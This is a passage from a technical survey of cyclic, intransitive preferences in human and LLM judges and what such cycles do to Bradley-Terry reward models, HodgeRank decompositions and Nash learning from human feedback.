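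May's participants judged each pair only once, so nobody knows how many would have cycled again. Mistakes could produce the same result if everyone shared one ranking, always chose correctly between adjacent spouses, and chose wrongly in 27% of the choices between the best and worst. That would be strange, because the best and worst options should be the easiest to tell apart. The result therefore suggests that some people compare spouses by counting attributes, but it can't establish what share of people do.

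Kivetz and Simonson also found cycles in people's product choices, but every product was missing an attribute value. Müller-Trede and colleagues used sound systems with invented attributes. Both experiments made it hard for people to evaluate each option separately. An annotator comparing two complete answers on a familiar subject may be able to do so.

In five experiments, Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) had people choose between pairs of ordinary products under conditions that encouraged them to rely more or less on their emotional reactions. Preferences were more consistent when people relied more on emotion. People may therefore be less consistent when they reason through a comparison than when they go by an overall feeling. But consistent judgments aren't necessarily accurate, and a feeling about a product predicts whether the buyer will enjoy it better than a feeling about a report predicts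 whether its claims are true.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of pooled choices against the triangle inequality. The sets included data from May, Kivetz and Simonson, and Lee and colleagues. Only four violated the inequality significantly, fewer than a 5% test should produce by chance. But pooling can hide individuals' cycles. Suppose 28% of a group choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the rest are spread evenly over the six possible rankings. Then 64% of the group choose A over B, 64% choose B over C, and 36% choose A over C. The sum in the triangle inequality is 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.92, which is within the limit of 1. Up to a third of such a group could follow the same cycle without the pooled choices violating the inequality. The pooled results are therefore weak evidence that the individuals were transitive.

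None of these experiments shows how often an ordinary person would cycle on options that differ in several familiar ways. Tversky's experiment, in which people chose between college applicants, best combines familiar attributes, complete information and repeated choices, but its participants were screened for intransitivity and repeated each choice only three times. The designers who compared images for Zhu and colleagues weren't selected for intransitivity and produced no cycles, but they judged the images on one criterion at a time.

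### When cycles are more likely

Researchers have tested some of the conditions that might encourage cycles, while theory only predicts the effect of others. In this table, "supported" means that cycles became more common under the condition or went mainly in the predicted direction.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close options with carefully chosen gaps | Supported | 13 of 36 students met Tversky's criterion with the original gambles, and 6 or 8 with other spacings. Butler and Pogrebna cut the cycle rate from 60% to 21% by changing the prizes in X and Z. |
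| Missing information | Supported | Kivetz and Simonson's participants cycled almost entirely in the predicted direction. |
| A display that blurs small differences | Supported, with a small effect | Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated about 6% with charts alone and 1% to 2% with numbers added. |
| Three or more attributes | Mostly predicted | The additive difference model allows more cycles. In pilot tests with two attributes, far fewer of Tversky's participants met his criterion, but he also ran those tests in groups. |
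| Difficult trade-offs | Mostly predicted | The choice rules require trade-offs for consistent cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues equalized average payoffs, 8 students instead of 4 exceeded the triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly in either case. |
| Little experience | Predicted, but not found so far | Poker players did no better than others in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment. In Butler and Pogrebna's, the cycle rate barely fell between rounds, from 27% to 26%. |
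| Time pressure | Only predicted | In one experiment that Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed, choices under time pressure helped predict who would cycle without it, but this doesn't show that time pressure causes cycles. |

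## What is known about people judging documents and long responses

Web pages are closer to a language model's answers than the options in most choice experiments, which fit on a card. The most direct count of one person's cycles over documents comes from research on web search. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees compared the pages that three search engines returned for 51 queries, with an average of about 12 different pages per query. They compared every pair, leaving out pages they had judged "Bad", and could not declare a tie. On average, more than 99% of triplets were transitive, and no assessor's rate was below 98%.

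Carterette and colleagues looked for cases in which an assessor preferred page A to page B and page B to page C, then checked whether the assessor also preferred A to C. An assessor choosing at random would pass this check half the time. A transitive triad contains one such case and a cycle contains three, so if they counted every case, a failure rate of 1% means that about one triad in 300 was a cycle.

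The pages had no obvious order, since two assessors who both stated a preference between the same two pages disagreed about 22% of the time. If assessors had shared one ranking and disagreed only because of slips, with the same error rate e on every pair, two verdicts would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A triad would be a cycle with half that probability, e(1 − e), so about 11% of triads would have been cycles. Slips that happen mostly on close pairs cause fewer cycles, but the observed rate of below 1% suggests that most disagreements were between people who each had a settled ranking of their own.

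Rorvig had earlier reached the same conclusion about relevance judgments, but Hui and Berberich later found less transitivity in a crowdsourcing study that allowed ties.

### Why the search assessors rarely cycled

The way the pages appeared on the screen may have helped. The assessor saw two pages at a time. The preferred page stayed and the next page replaced the other, so the assessor didn't need to reread the preferred one. After comparing it with all the others, the assessor started again with the next two pages. In the earlier example about heat-pump costs, the annotator notices B's error when comparing B with A but misses it when comparing B with C. Someone who made those comparisons seconds apart would probably remember the error.

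The median preference took 2.87 seconds, so judging all 66 pairs among 12 pages would take about three minutes. Assessors' criteria would have little time to change, and assessors could remember their earlier verdicts and stay consistent with them. Even when a page was new, the median was only 3.89 seconds. That is too short to weigh a page's coverage against its reliability, so the assessors probably went by an overall impression, which works much like a score.

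The effect of dropping "Bad" pages is harder to judge. An assessor never saw such a page again, so it couldn't win a later comparison by mistake. If Carterette and colleagues counted it as losing to every other page, no triad that included it could be a cycle. If they left such pages out, the remaining pages were closer in quality, which should have made cycles more likely. All six assessors also had experience judging web pages.

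The judges had several things to weigh under the guidelines, including a page's topic, how easily a reader could find the relevant part, and whether the site was trustworthy. Having several attributes to weigh is evidently not enough to make cycles common when people judge quickly and in one sitting.

### Short arguments and student essays

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, report a similar figure for written arguments. Of the 892 sets of three arguments with labels on all three pairs, 96.2% were transitive. But each label is the majority choice of about 16 people, so the other 3.8% are cycles in the majority choices. Some of these cycles may have come from people who were each consistent, and the majority vote may have hidden cycles in individuals' judgments.

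The material was also easy to compare. Each argument was 8 to 36 words long, and Toledo and colleagues had paired only arguments whose separate quality scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst arguments in a triad were therefore at least 0.4 apart.

Student essays are closer in length to a model's answers. In *comparative judgment*, an alternative to marking, judges see two pieces of work side by side and choose the better one, usually with very brief instructions. A statistical model, such as Bradley–Terry, then combines the judges' choices into one scale. According to the English exam board AQA, an essay's position on the scale depends on how often judges choose it and on the positions of the essays it is compared with.

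Nobody seems to have published a count of cycles by individual essay judges. Organizers usually spread the pairs over many judges, so one judge seldom compares all three pairs among three essays, which makes cycles difficult to count. Researchers instead report how well the scale built from all the judges' decisions separates the essays. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) cites an overview of 16 exercises in which this measure ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. According to *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, comparative judgment is also reliable for second-language essays of about 600 words, more than twice the length in most earlier work of this kind.

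A reliable scale doesn't mean that each judge was transitive. If two judges' cycles run in opposite directions, they cancel out in the pooled scores. *Marking reliability studies 2017* likewise found that examiners' choices fitted a single scale well, but took this as a sign that the examiners agreed with one another. Checking each judge against the shared scale doesn't reliably show who was transitive either. A judge who cycles among three nearly equal essays looks normal, because the model predicts almost random choices there, while a judge with a settled but unusual ranking looks unreliable.

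The essay research is more useful for what it suggests about how people compare long texts. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* points out that comparative judgement grew out of work with stimuli that people can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting samples. With long texts, a judge may have to recall the first while reading the second. The assessment researcher Tom Bramley has suggested that one text may then affect how the judge reads the other, or that the judge may instead measure each text against an internal standard. Influence between texts would make cycles more likely because it lets a text's score change from one pair to the next, while using an internal standard would make them less likely.

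### Language-model data that could supply a count

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions "the absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences". Since then, no published study appears to have counted cycles in individual annotators' judgments of language-model responses, although the data to do so may already exist.

OpenAI released a large set of human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each record includes the post, the two summaries and an ID for the worker who compared them, according to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). A researcher could group the records by worker and post to find cases where one worker compared all three pairs among three summaries. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyzes more than 177,000 of these comparisons for another purpose. Its model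 assigns each summary a single quality value across all comparisons, so it can account for a cycle only as noise.

A count of cycles in this release would still leave much uncertain, because the summaries are only a sentence or two long and a worker who judged each pair once may have given cyclic judgments by mistake.

OpenAI's later project on summarizing books had a more suitable design. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) explains that labelers compared up to three pairs among three summaries of the same text, because reading the text took much of the effort of each comparison. A single labeler could therefore complete a triad. Labelers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7, both overall and on the main criteria, so a researcher could check which criterion favored the winner in each pair. However, the ratings may also have prevented cycles, because a labeler who had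 just rated three summaries 6, 5 and 3 overall would have to contradict that ranking to produce one.

Other projects use designs in which cycles can't appear. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three long research reports at once, and the researchers derived the pairwise verdicts from the ranking. In the evaluations that the AI company Cohere describes in *Command A* (2025), annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then choose between them. Cohere compares each model with the same fixed competitor but doesn't compare those models with each other, so one of the three comparisons needed for a cycle is always missing.

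Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes routinely counting cycles to check annotators, because this doesn't require them to judge anything twice. Amidei offers no data for the proposal and warns that the check works best for a narrow criterion such as grammar. This warning applies directly to long responses. Annotators judging overall quality may use one aspect for one pair and a different aspect for the next, and Amidei doesn't regard the resulting cycle as strictly a failure of consistency.

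### Repeated judgments of long answers

The best evidence about how individual annotators judge long answers comes from asking them the same question twice. SciArena is a website where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote between two long answers with citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts judged 400 pairs again at least two weeks after their first vote. They gave the same verdict 94% of the time overall and at least 91% of the time in each of four broad disciplines. A second expert in a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time.

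These figures are high for such demanding material, so random slips probably don't produce many cycles. If slips explain all the disagreement and are equally common on every pair, the earlier calculation gives a cycle rate of 3%, half of the 6% disagreement. The true rate could be lower, because SciArena also lets people vote for a tie or call both answers bad, and some of the 6% may be changes between a preference and one of these options. It could be higher for triads of similar answers, because SciArena picks its two models at random and many of the pairs may have had a clear winner.

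Repeat agreement cannot detect cycles that come from a stable rule, because an annotator who gives the same three cyclic verdicts two weeks later scores 100%. To find such cycles, Zhao and colleagues would have needed a third answer to each question and the same expert's verdicts on the two additional pairs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a much less favorable picture of annotators, but they studied ratings rather than comparisons. They used PRISM, in which people scored responses from language models, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

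The second figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency, because the prompts in four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the rating differences were above 15 points. Even so, one PRISM annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

PRISM included 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these to people having no real preference, often because the exchange gave them nothing to have a preference about, and another 14 to judgments made up on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If an annotator's criteria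 change like this between pairs, their verdicts can form a cycle.

In PluriHarms, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of a prompt as harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency was not just random noise that averaging would cancel. Part of this link may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency may therefore favor people who rate nearly everything as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

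None of this evidence measures how often cycles occur. An annotator who becomes stricter during the week gives lower ratings on Friday than on Monday, but may still choose the same response in every pair on both days, because both responses lose points. Unstable ratings therefore exaggerate how unstable pairwise verdicts would be. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that more widely used datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice, so few of them can be used to check even whether ratings are stable.

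### What decides a choice between long answers

Cycles like the one in the heat-pump example require different attributes to decide different pairs. Research on why people choose as they do shows that many attributes matter, but not how one person combines them.

Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes on answers by o3, then one of the strongest models, and found that its answers gave more detail about the cited papers, used more precise terminology, were better structured and covered more. Across all votes, people tended to favor longer answers. They also favored answers whose citations supported the claims, but the number of citations hardly mattered. The votes come from many people and many questions, so they can't show whether one expert would choose A over B for its citations and then B over C for its coverage.

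Jahan and colleagues used automatic tools to score long answers on nine qualities and tested which differences predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness had the most influence, while factuality, conciseness and three other qualities had a moderate effect. Their model is a sum with fixed weights, so it cannot produce a cycle. It predicted choices about as well as the best language models used as judges. A weighted sum therefore summarizes a crowd's choices reasonably well, but individuals may still depart from it in different ways.

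There is some evidence about individual judges of essays. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews work by Lesterhuis and colleagues, who identified four types of judge. All four types concentrated on argumentation and organization, but they differed in what else they considered. For example, one type paid particular attention to language and another to the use of sources. A main criterion followed by secondary ones resembles the priority order behind a lexicographic semiorder, but it also resembles an ordinary weighted sum in which argumentation has the largest weight. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how a judge chooses when two essays are close but not equal on argumentation.

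### From short options to long responses

The argument for expecting cycles when annotators compare long responses has several steps. The table separates what researchers have observed from what would have to carry over to long responses.

| Feature of long responses | Evidence | Inference about cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Many attributes | Several qualities predict choices between long answers. Search assessors had several criteria and rarely cycled. | Cycles are possible, but not necessarily common. |
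| Trade-offs between similar responses | Changing the gaps between gambles changed how often people cycled. Judges of translated texts and essays find close pairs harder. | Cycles should be concentrated among responses with different strengths and similar overall quality. |
| Attributes that readers must infer from prose | Hiding exact numbers made cycles slightly more common in one set of experiments on gambles. | Annotators may ignore small differences they can't measure, or fall back on an overall impression. |
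| Heavy reading | Pooled judgments of 600-word essays remained reliable. | Annotators may forget details or notice a flaw in only one of two comparisons. |
| Skimming | Search assessors decided in about three seconds and rarely cycled. | Skimming for an overall impression should reduce cycles. Skimming that catches different errors each time should increase them. |
| Long gaps between comparisons | Experts usually repeated their verdicts after two weeks. | Criteria may still change between pairs, especially close ones. |

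Skimming may be common even among conscientious judges. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* reports one exercise in which judges took 33 seconds per pair of experimental reports. In another, with primary-school writing, the faster half took 3 minutes 15 seconds on average, although marking the same scripts in detail would have taken an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. Faster judges were no less accurate in the few studies that have checked. Judges who work this fast are probably comparing impressions. More careful reading won't necessarily make verdicts more transitive, because an annotator who reads closely has more individual strengths and weaknesses to trade off.

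The strongest argument against applying these findings to long responses is that the experiments with products and sound systems made it hard to evaluate each option separately. Annotators who read each report in full before comparing, as Lv and colleagues' experts do, can form an opinion of each one first. If most of them stick to those opinions, the results from search assessors are a better guide to their judgments than the results from experiments with gambles.

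But those experts then read the reports a second time and compare them dimension by dimension, so the choice experiments become relevant again. They also compare slowly, do other work between pairs, and no longer have the previous winner on the screen. All the conditions that may have kept the search assessors consistent are missing, and no experiment has removed them one at a time to see which mattered.

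The rate of cycles could depend as much on how similar the responses are as on how annotators compare them. The 3% estimate from SciArena applies to pairs of answers from randomly chosen models. Suppose a project keeps the best three of many responses, and an annotator whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model picks A over B only 60% of the time, and B over C only 60% of the time. If the annotator judged each of the three pairs once, the choices would form a cycle about 22% of the time, even though the annotator has no cyclic preference. A high cycle rate on closely matched responses would therefore be weak evidence that Tversky's findings apply to these judgments. It would be much stronger evidence if the same annotator repeated the same cycle weeks later.

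## What cyclic labels do to reward models and rankings

Suppose an annotator judges the three heat-pump answers many times and picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Training chooses scores to minimize the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. At the best scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, or half overall. Equal scores predict this, so A, B and C get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

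The average loss is then ln 2, or 0.693, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A model that could set each pair's probability separately would predict two thirds and reach 0.637. The gap is small because two-to-one preferences are hard to predict. If the annotator followed the cycle every time, the scores would still be equal and the loss still 0.693, but a model that set each pair's probability separately could reach zero.

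A single label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. In a complete cycle, each answer wins once and loses once, so the three changes cancel if the scores start equal and bring the scores closer together if they differ. A complete cycle therefore mainly wastes work, but an incomplete one does more damage.

### When a pair is missing

If the project never collects the comparison between C and A, the remaining two pairs fit perfectly. A's score is 0.69 above B's, and B's is 0.69 above C's. The model then predicts that the annotator would pick A over C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out a different pair gives a different order:

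| Missing pair | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Annotator's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A over C, 80% | 33% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 80% | 33% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 80% | 33% |

In each case the loss on the collected pairs is 0.637, the lowest possible, so the training results would not reveal a problem. The loss on the missing pair would be 1.15, much worse than guessing. Many projects collect only one pair per prompt, so missing pairs are the more realistic case.

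Comparing every pair doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ranking also depends on which responses the project sampled. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled candidates. If a near copy of C is added to the cycle, and it ties with C and does equally well against A and B, then B wins 56% of its comparisons on average, C and its copy 50%, and A 44%. B comes first because it beats both C and the copy. Near copies are common because language models often produce the same answer in different words.

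The next stage of training can magnify such errors. Halpern and colleagues give the standard result that training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training follows the scores. When the comparison of C and A is missing, A's score is 1.39 above C's. Training then multiplies A's probability relative to C's by 4 at β = 1 and by 64 at β = 3, although the annotator prefers C.

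### Separating the cyclic part

HodgeRank, a method by Jiang and colleagues that Pokharel and colleagues summarize, splits pairwise data into a part that scores can explain and a part they can't. One way to apply it is to convert each preference into log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often one answer wins than loses. If scores explained everything, the log-odds would be differences between scores, and going around the triad they would add up to zero:

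(sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0

In the example, each of the three preferences has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69, so they add up to 2.08 around the cycle. When all pairs have equal weight, HodgeRank divides this total evenly among the three pairs and treats 0.69 per pair as cyclic. This accounts for the whole of each preference, which is why the scores all came out equal.

Most preferences would be a mixture. Suppose another annotator picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 67% of the time:

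| Preference | Rate | Log-odds | Part due to scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C over A | 33% | −0.69 | −1.39 | 0.69 |

The cyclic part is as large as before, but this annotator's majority preferences follow the order A, B, C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) explains that a cyclic part produces intransitive preferences only when it dominates the part due to scores. In a triad, it has to exceed the score difference between the best and worst responses, which is 1.39 here. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices recovers the correct order but gives the wrong probabilities, predicting 67% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C.

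*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that the split doesn't depend on the formula that turns these values into probabilities. The comparisons do have to form closed loops, so if a triad is missing one pair, its cyclic part is zero whatever the annotator thinks. With four responses, a project might compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D. HodgeRank assigns a contradiction around such a loop to a third, *harmonic* part, because no single triad contains it.

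### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers know more about cycles in language models' judgments than in human annotators' because models can compare every pair without fatigue. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge responses to the varied instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They ran each comparison in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4% of cases when the three responses came from models of clearly different strength, and in 8% when the models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 21% to 23% of cases regardless of how similar the models were, close to the 25% expected from random choice.

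Much of this came from position bias, a tendency to prefer the response shown first, or the one shown second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, switching the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge applying different criteria to different pairs. That would resemble the human annotator's cycle, but their data don't show which criteria the judge used.

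Cycles on individual instructions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. Among 20 models, they found no case where one model usually beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline, but the rankings still depended on the choice of baseline. When they tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation with rankings based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

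*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from each response to every other, not the share of triads that are cyclic. A verdict that flips when the two responses swap order counts as a tie. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses perfectly but flips on each pair of neighbors. The ties link all seven into one group, so the rate is 100% without a single cycle. If the judge instead makes only one mistake, preferring the worst response to the best, the rate is again 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are cycles. Because the measure easily reaches high values with seven responses per question, the 68% isn't comparable to Xu and colleagues' 4% to 8%.

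*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports fewer strict cycles. GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads were cycles, depending on the judge. The paper emphasizes that a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and up to two thirds on other criteria, but eight summaries form 56 triads, so even a low rate affects many documents. If cycles were scattered at random, a rate of 0.8% would affect about 36% of documents, close to the 33% observed for the judge with that rate. The judge with the highest rate, Mistral-Small-3.1, had cycles concentrated on particular documents. Random scattering would affect about 90% of its documents, but only half had a cycle, and on one document 30% of triads were cyclic.

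Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays. Like Yu and colleagues, they treated a flipped verdict as a tie, but they counted strict cycles separately and found a rate of 0.0% for every judge. In between 4% and 29% of triads, the judge tied A with B and B with C but consistently preferred A to C. This milder violation of transitivity is expected from anyone who can't see small differences.

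Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, also found strong position bias and few cycles. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared similar-length summaries of 200 science articles. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, swapping the order of the summaries flipped 24% to 53% of verdicts, usually in favor of the summary next to the article. Of the triads in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, at most 1.7% were cycles. But in the worst settings, only 117 to 161 of 800 triads met that condition, and they note that finding no cycles among 117 triads is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

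These low rates are partly due to the procedure, because dropping verdicts that flip, or treating them as ties, removes many of the close comparisons where cycles are most likely. Projects with human annotators usually record one forced choice in one order, so close comparisons stay in the data and can form cycles. Also, none of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

A judge with few cycles isn't necessarily accurate. In Brocai and Becker's test, the small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of reading passages when their order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet Gemma's final ranking matched the teachers' ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.69. Consistency on pairs that people rated far apart predicted accuracy well. Non-transitivity predicted it less well, and that link was not statistically significant across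 the 12 combinations of judge and text collection. In Pokharel and colleagues' tests on housing and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen gave the most stable ranking from run to run.

### Filtering and relabeling

Developers who train on pairwise labels can try to remove contradictions before training. Yu and colleagues find each group of responses linked by cycles, rank the responses in it by number of wins, and keep only the verdicts that agree with that ranking. In a simple cycle of three, each response has one win, so all three tie and the method discards every verdict. Across their five datasets, about 80% of the verdicts remained.

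A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained to act as a judge using Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Filtering those verdicts lowered the average share of tangled responses from 64% to 51%. Removing a random 20% of the data gave about the same result as removing nothing, so the improvement doesn't come from having less data. Agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Some of the gain in consistency may come from reduced position bias, because the filter keeps at most one of the two verdicts on a pair when they change with the order of the responses.

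*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger cleanup that doesn't target cycles. Human annotators first verified a smaller set of labels, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. In the final stage, the developers kept existing labels when their best reward model confidently agreed with them and had the remaining pairs checked automatically. They reduced 40 million pairs to 26 million and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models, the largest of which outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. This is good evidence that careful labeling helps, but it doesn't show how much cycles had hurt earlier models.

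Checking labels against a reward model also affects cycles, because the model's scores can match at most two of the three verdicts. The third is sent for relabeling or removal. This helps if the third verdict was a slip. If the annotator really has cyclic preferences, the filter recreates the missing-pair problem, and the reward model learns a confident order that the annotator doesn't hold. Yu and colleagues' filter avoids this in a simple cycle by dropping all three verdicts.

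Without further information, reversing one verdict to remove a cycle does not help recover the true order. When every pair has been compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on each response's number of wins, and every response in a three-way cycle has one. The cycle therefore gives no information about the true order, and reversing a verdict at random recovers it one time in six, the same as guessing. Gupta and Kumar tried a more careful repair, which reverses as few verdicts as possible across all eight systems. Agreement with the human ranking improved for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Each change came from a single pair of systems switching places, so the test was too small to detect a modest benefit. They recommend using cycles to find documents that need human attention instead.

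### Models that can represent cycles

Other researchers change the model instead of the labels. A model that reads both responses together can give any probability to any pair, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The General Preference Model, the starting point for *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In its simplest form, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another are a constant times the sine of the angle between them, measured in a fixed direction. If A, B and C are a third of a circle apart and the constant is 0.8, each preference in the cycle has log-odds of 0.69. The model therefore predicts a probability of two thirds for each preference and reaches the loss of 0.637 that single scores could not reach.

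The circle has trouble with a fourth answer, D, that is better than all three. To beat a response, D has to be less than half a circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points don't fit into half a circle. More dimensions make room for D, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats every member. Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

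log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ

Here r is the score, v is the response's list of numbers, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j switch places. This is the same division as in HodgeRank, except that the model learns to predict both parts for responses it hasn't seen. D beats A, B and C if its score is more than 0.8 above each of theirs, and those three can still form their cycle.

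With a small base model, Gemma-2B-it, the combined model scored 1.23 points higher on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains over both the Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model picks the best response, so the gain isn't evidence that the cyclic term learned real cycles in human judgments. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no cycles, and scores alone could fit it. Anything the cyclic term learns from such data depends on how the model generalizes from one prompt to another. If the labels come from many people, the cyclic term may also reflect disagreement between annotators who are each consistent.

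A developer who has a cyclic preference model still needs to decide what the language model should write. *Nash learning from human feedback*, introduced by Munos and colleagues, treats this as a game between two language models. Huang and colleagues state the goal as

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The developer looks for the model π whose responses do best against the toughest possible rival π′. If π always gives answer A, a rival that always gives C wins two thirds of the time. Giving A, B and C equally often is the only mixture that guarantees a 50% win rate against any rival that uses these three answers.

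For a single balanced cycle, Nash learning changes little in practice. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers equal scores, so training leaves their relative probabilities alone and users get a mixture, as they do with Nash learning. The methods differ once someone adds the near copy of C. The Nash solution divides C's third between the two versions and leaves A and B at a third each, while the Bradley–Terry scores now favor B. Nash learning is therefore useful here mainly because it depends less on which responses the project sampled, though it still gives the town's officials one of three flawed answers at random.

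### When a cycle is worth keeping

A model that can represent cycles can also memorize accidental ones. If an annotator who finds three responses equally good happens to produce a cycle, a flexible model could fit those three labels almost perfectly, but its predictions for a second round of labels would be right only half the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give the three responses equal scores, which is correct in this case. Brocai and Becker point out that reversing a single verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two responses' scores, so a mistake on a close pair does little harm to a ranking and tends to average out.

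Some researchers have found cycles that aren't accidental. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas, including jokes and moral dilemmas. They tested whether one set of scores with random noise could explain the choices. Any such model requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The annotator with rates of 80%, 80% and 67% breaks this rule without having a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than noise would produce in nearly every case, even with the question's wording and order fixed. A model that switches between several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

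They suggest that the separate rankings may reflect different values that different users would endorse. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but several models' choices also required multiple rankings on the two factual tasks. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's choices about which of two American cities has more people. Those rankings can't all be right, so a pattern that noise doesn't explain may still consist of systematic mistakes.

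The same is true of human annotators. An annotator who noticed B's wrong cost estimate only when A supplied a source would produce that cycle reliably. A reward model that learned the cycle would predict the annotator's verdicts better, but it would also learn to overlook B's error whenever the answer compared with B has no source. Repeated verdicts can show that a cycle is stable, but someone still has to find out why the annotator produces it.

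Whether a stable cycle belongs in the model depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict votes between two visible answers should keep it, but one who wants the best answer for one user would learn more from knowing that A won on accuracy, B on completeness and C on clarity.

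## Rating each attribute separately

Developers can find out which attribute favors which response by having annotators rate the attributes one at a time and then calculating the preferences. If the calculation is the same for every response, the preferences can't form a cycle. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the attributes, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
2. Rate each response once on each attribute.
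3. Give each attribute a weight, and keep the weights the same for every response to the prompt.
4. Multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results.
5. Prefer the response with the higher total, and count equal totals as a tie.

Suppose the annotator from the first section rates each of the three heat-pump answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, which the project weights at 50%, 30% and 20%.

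| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 |
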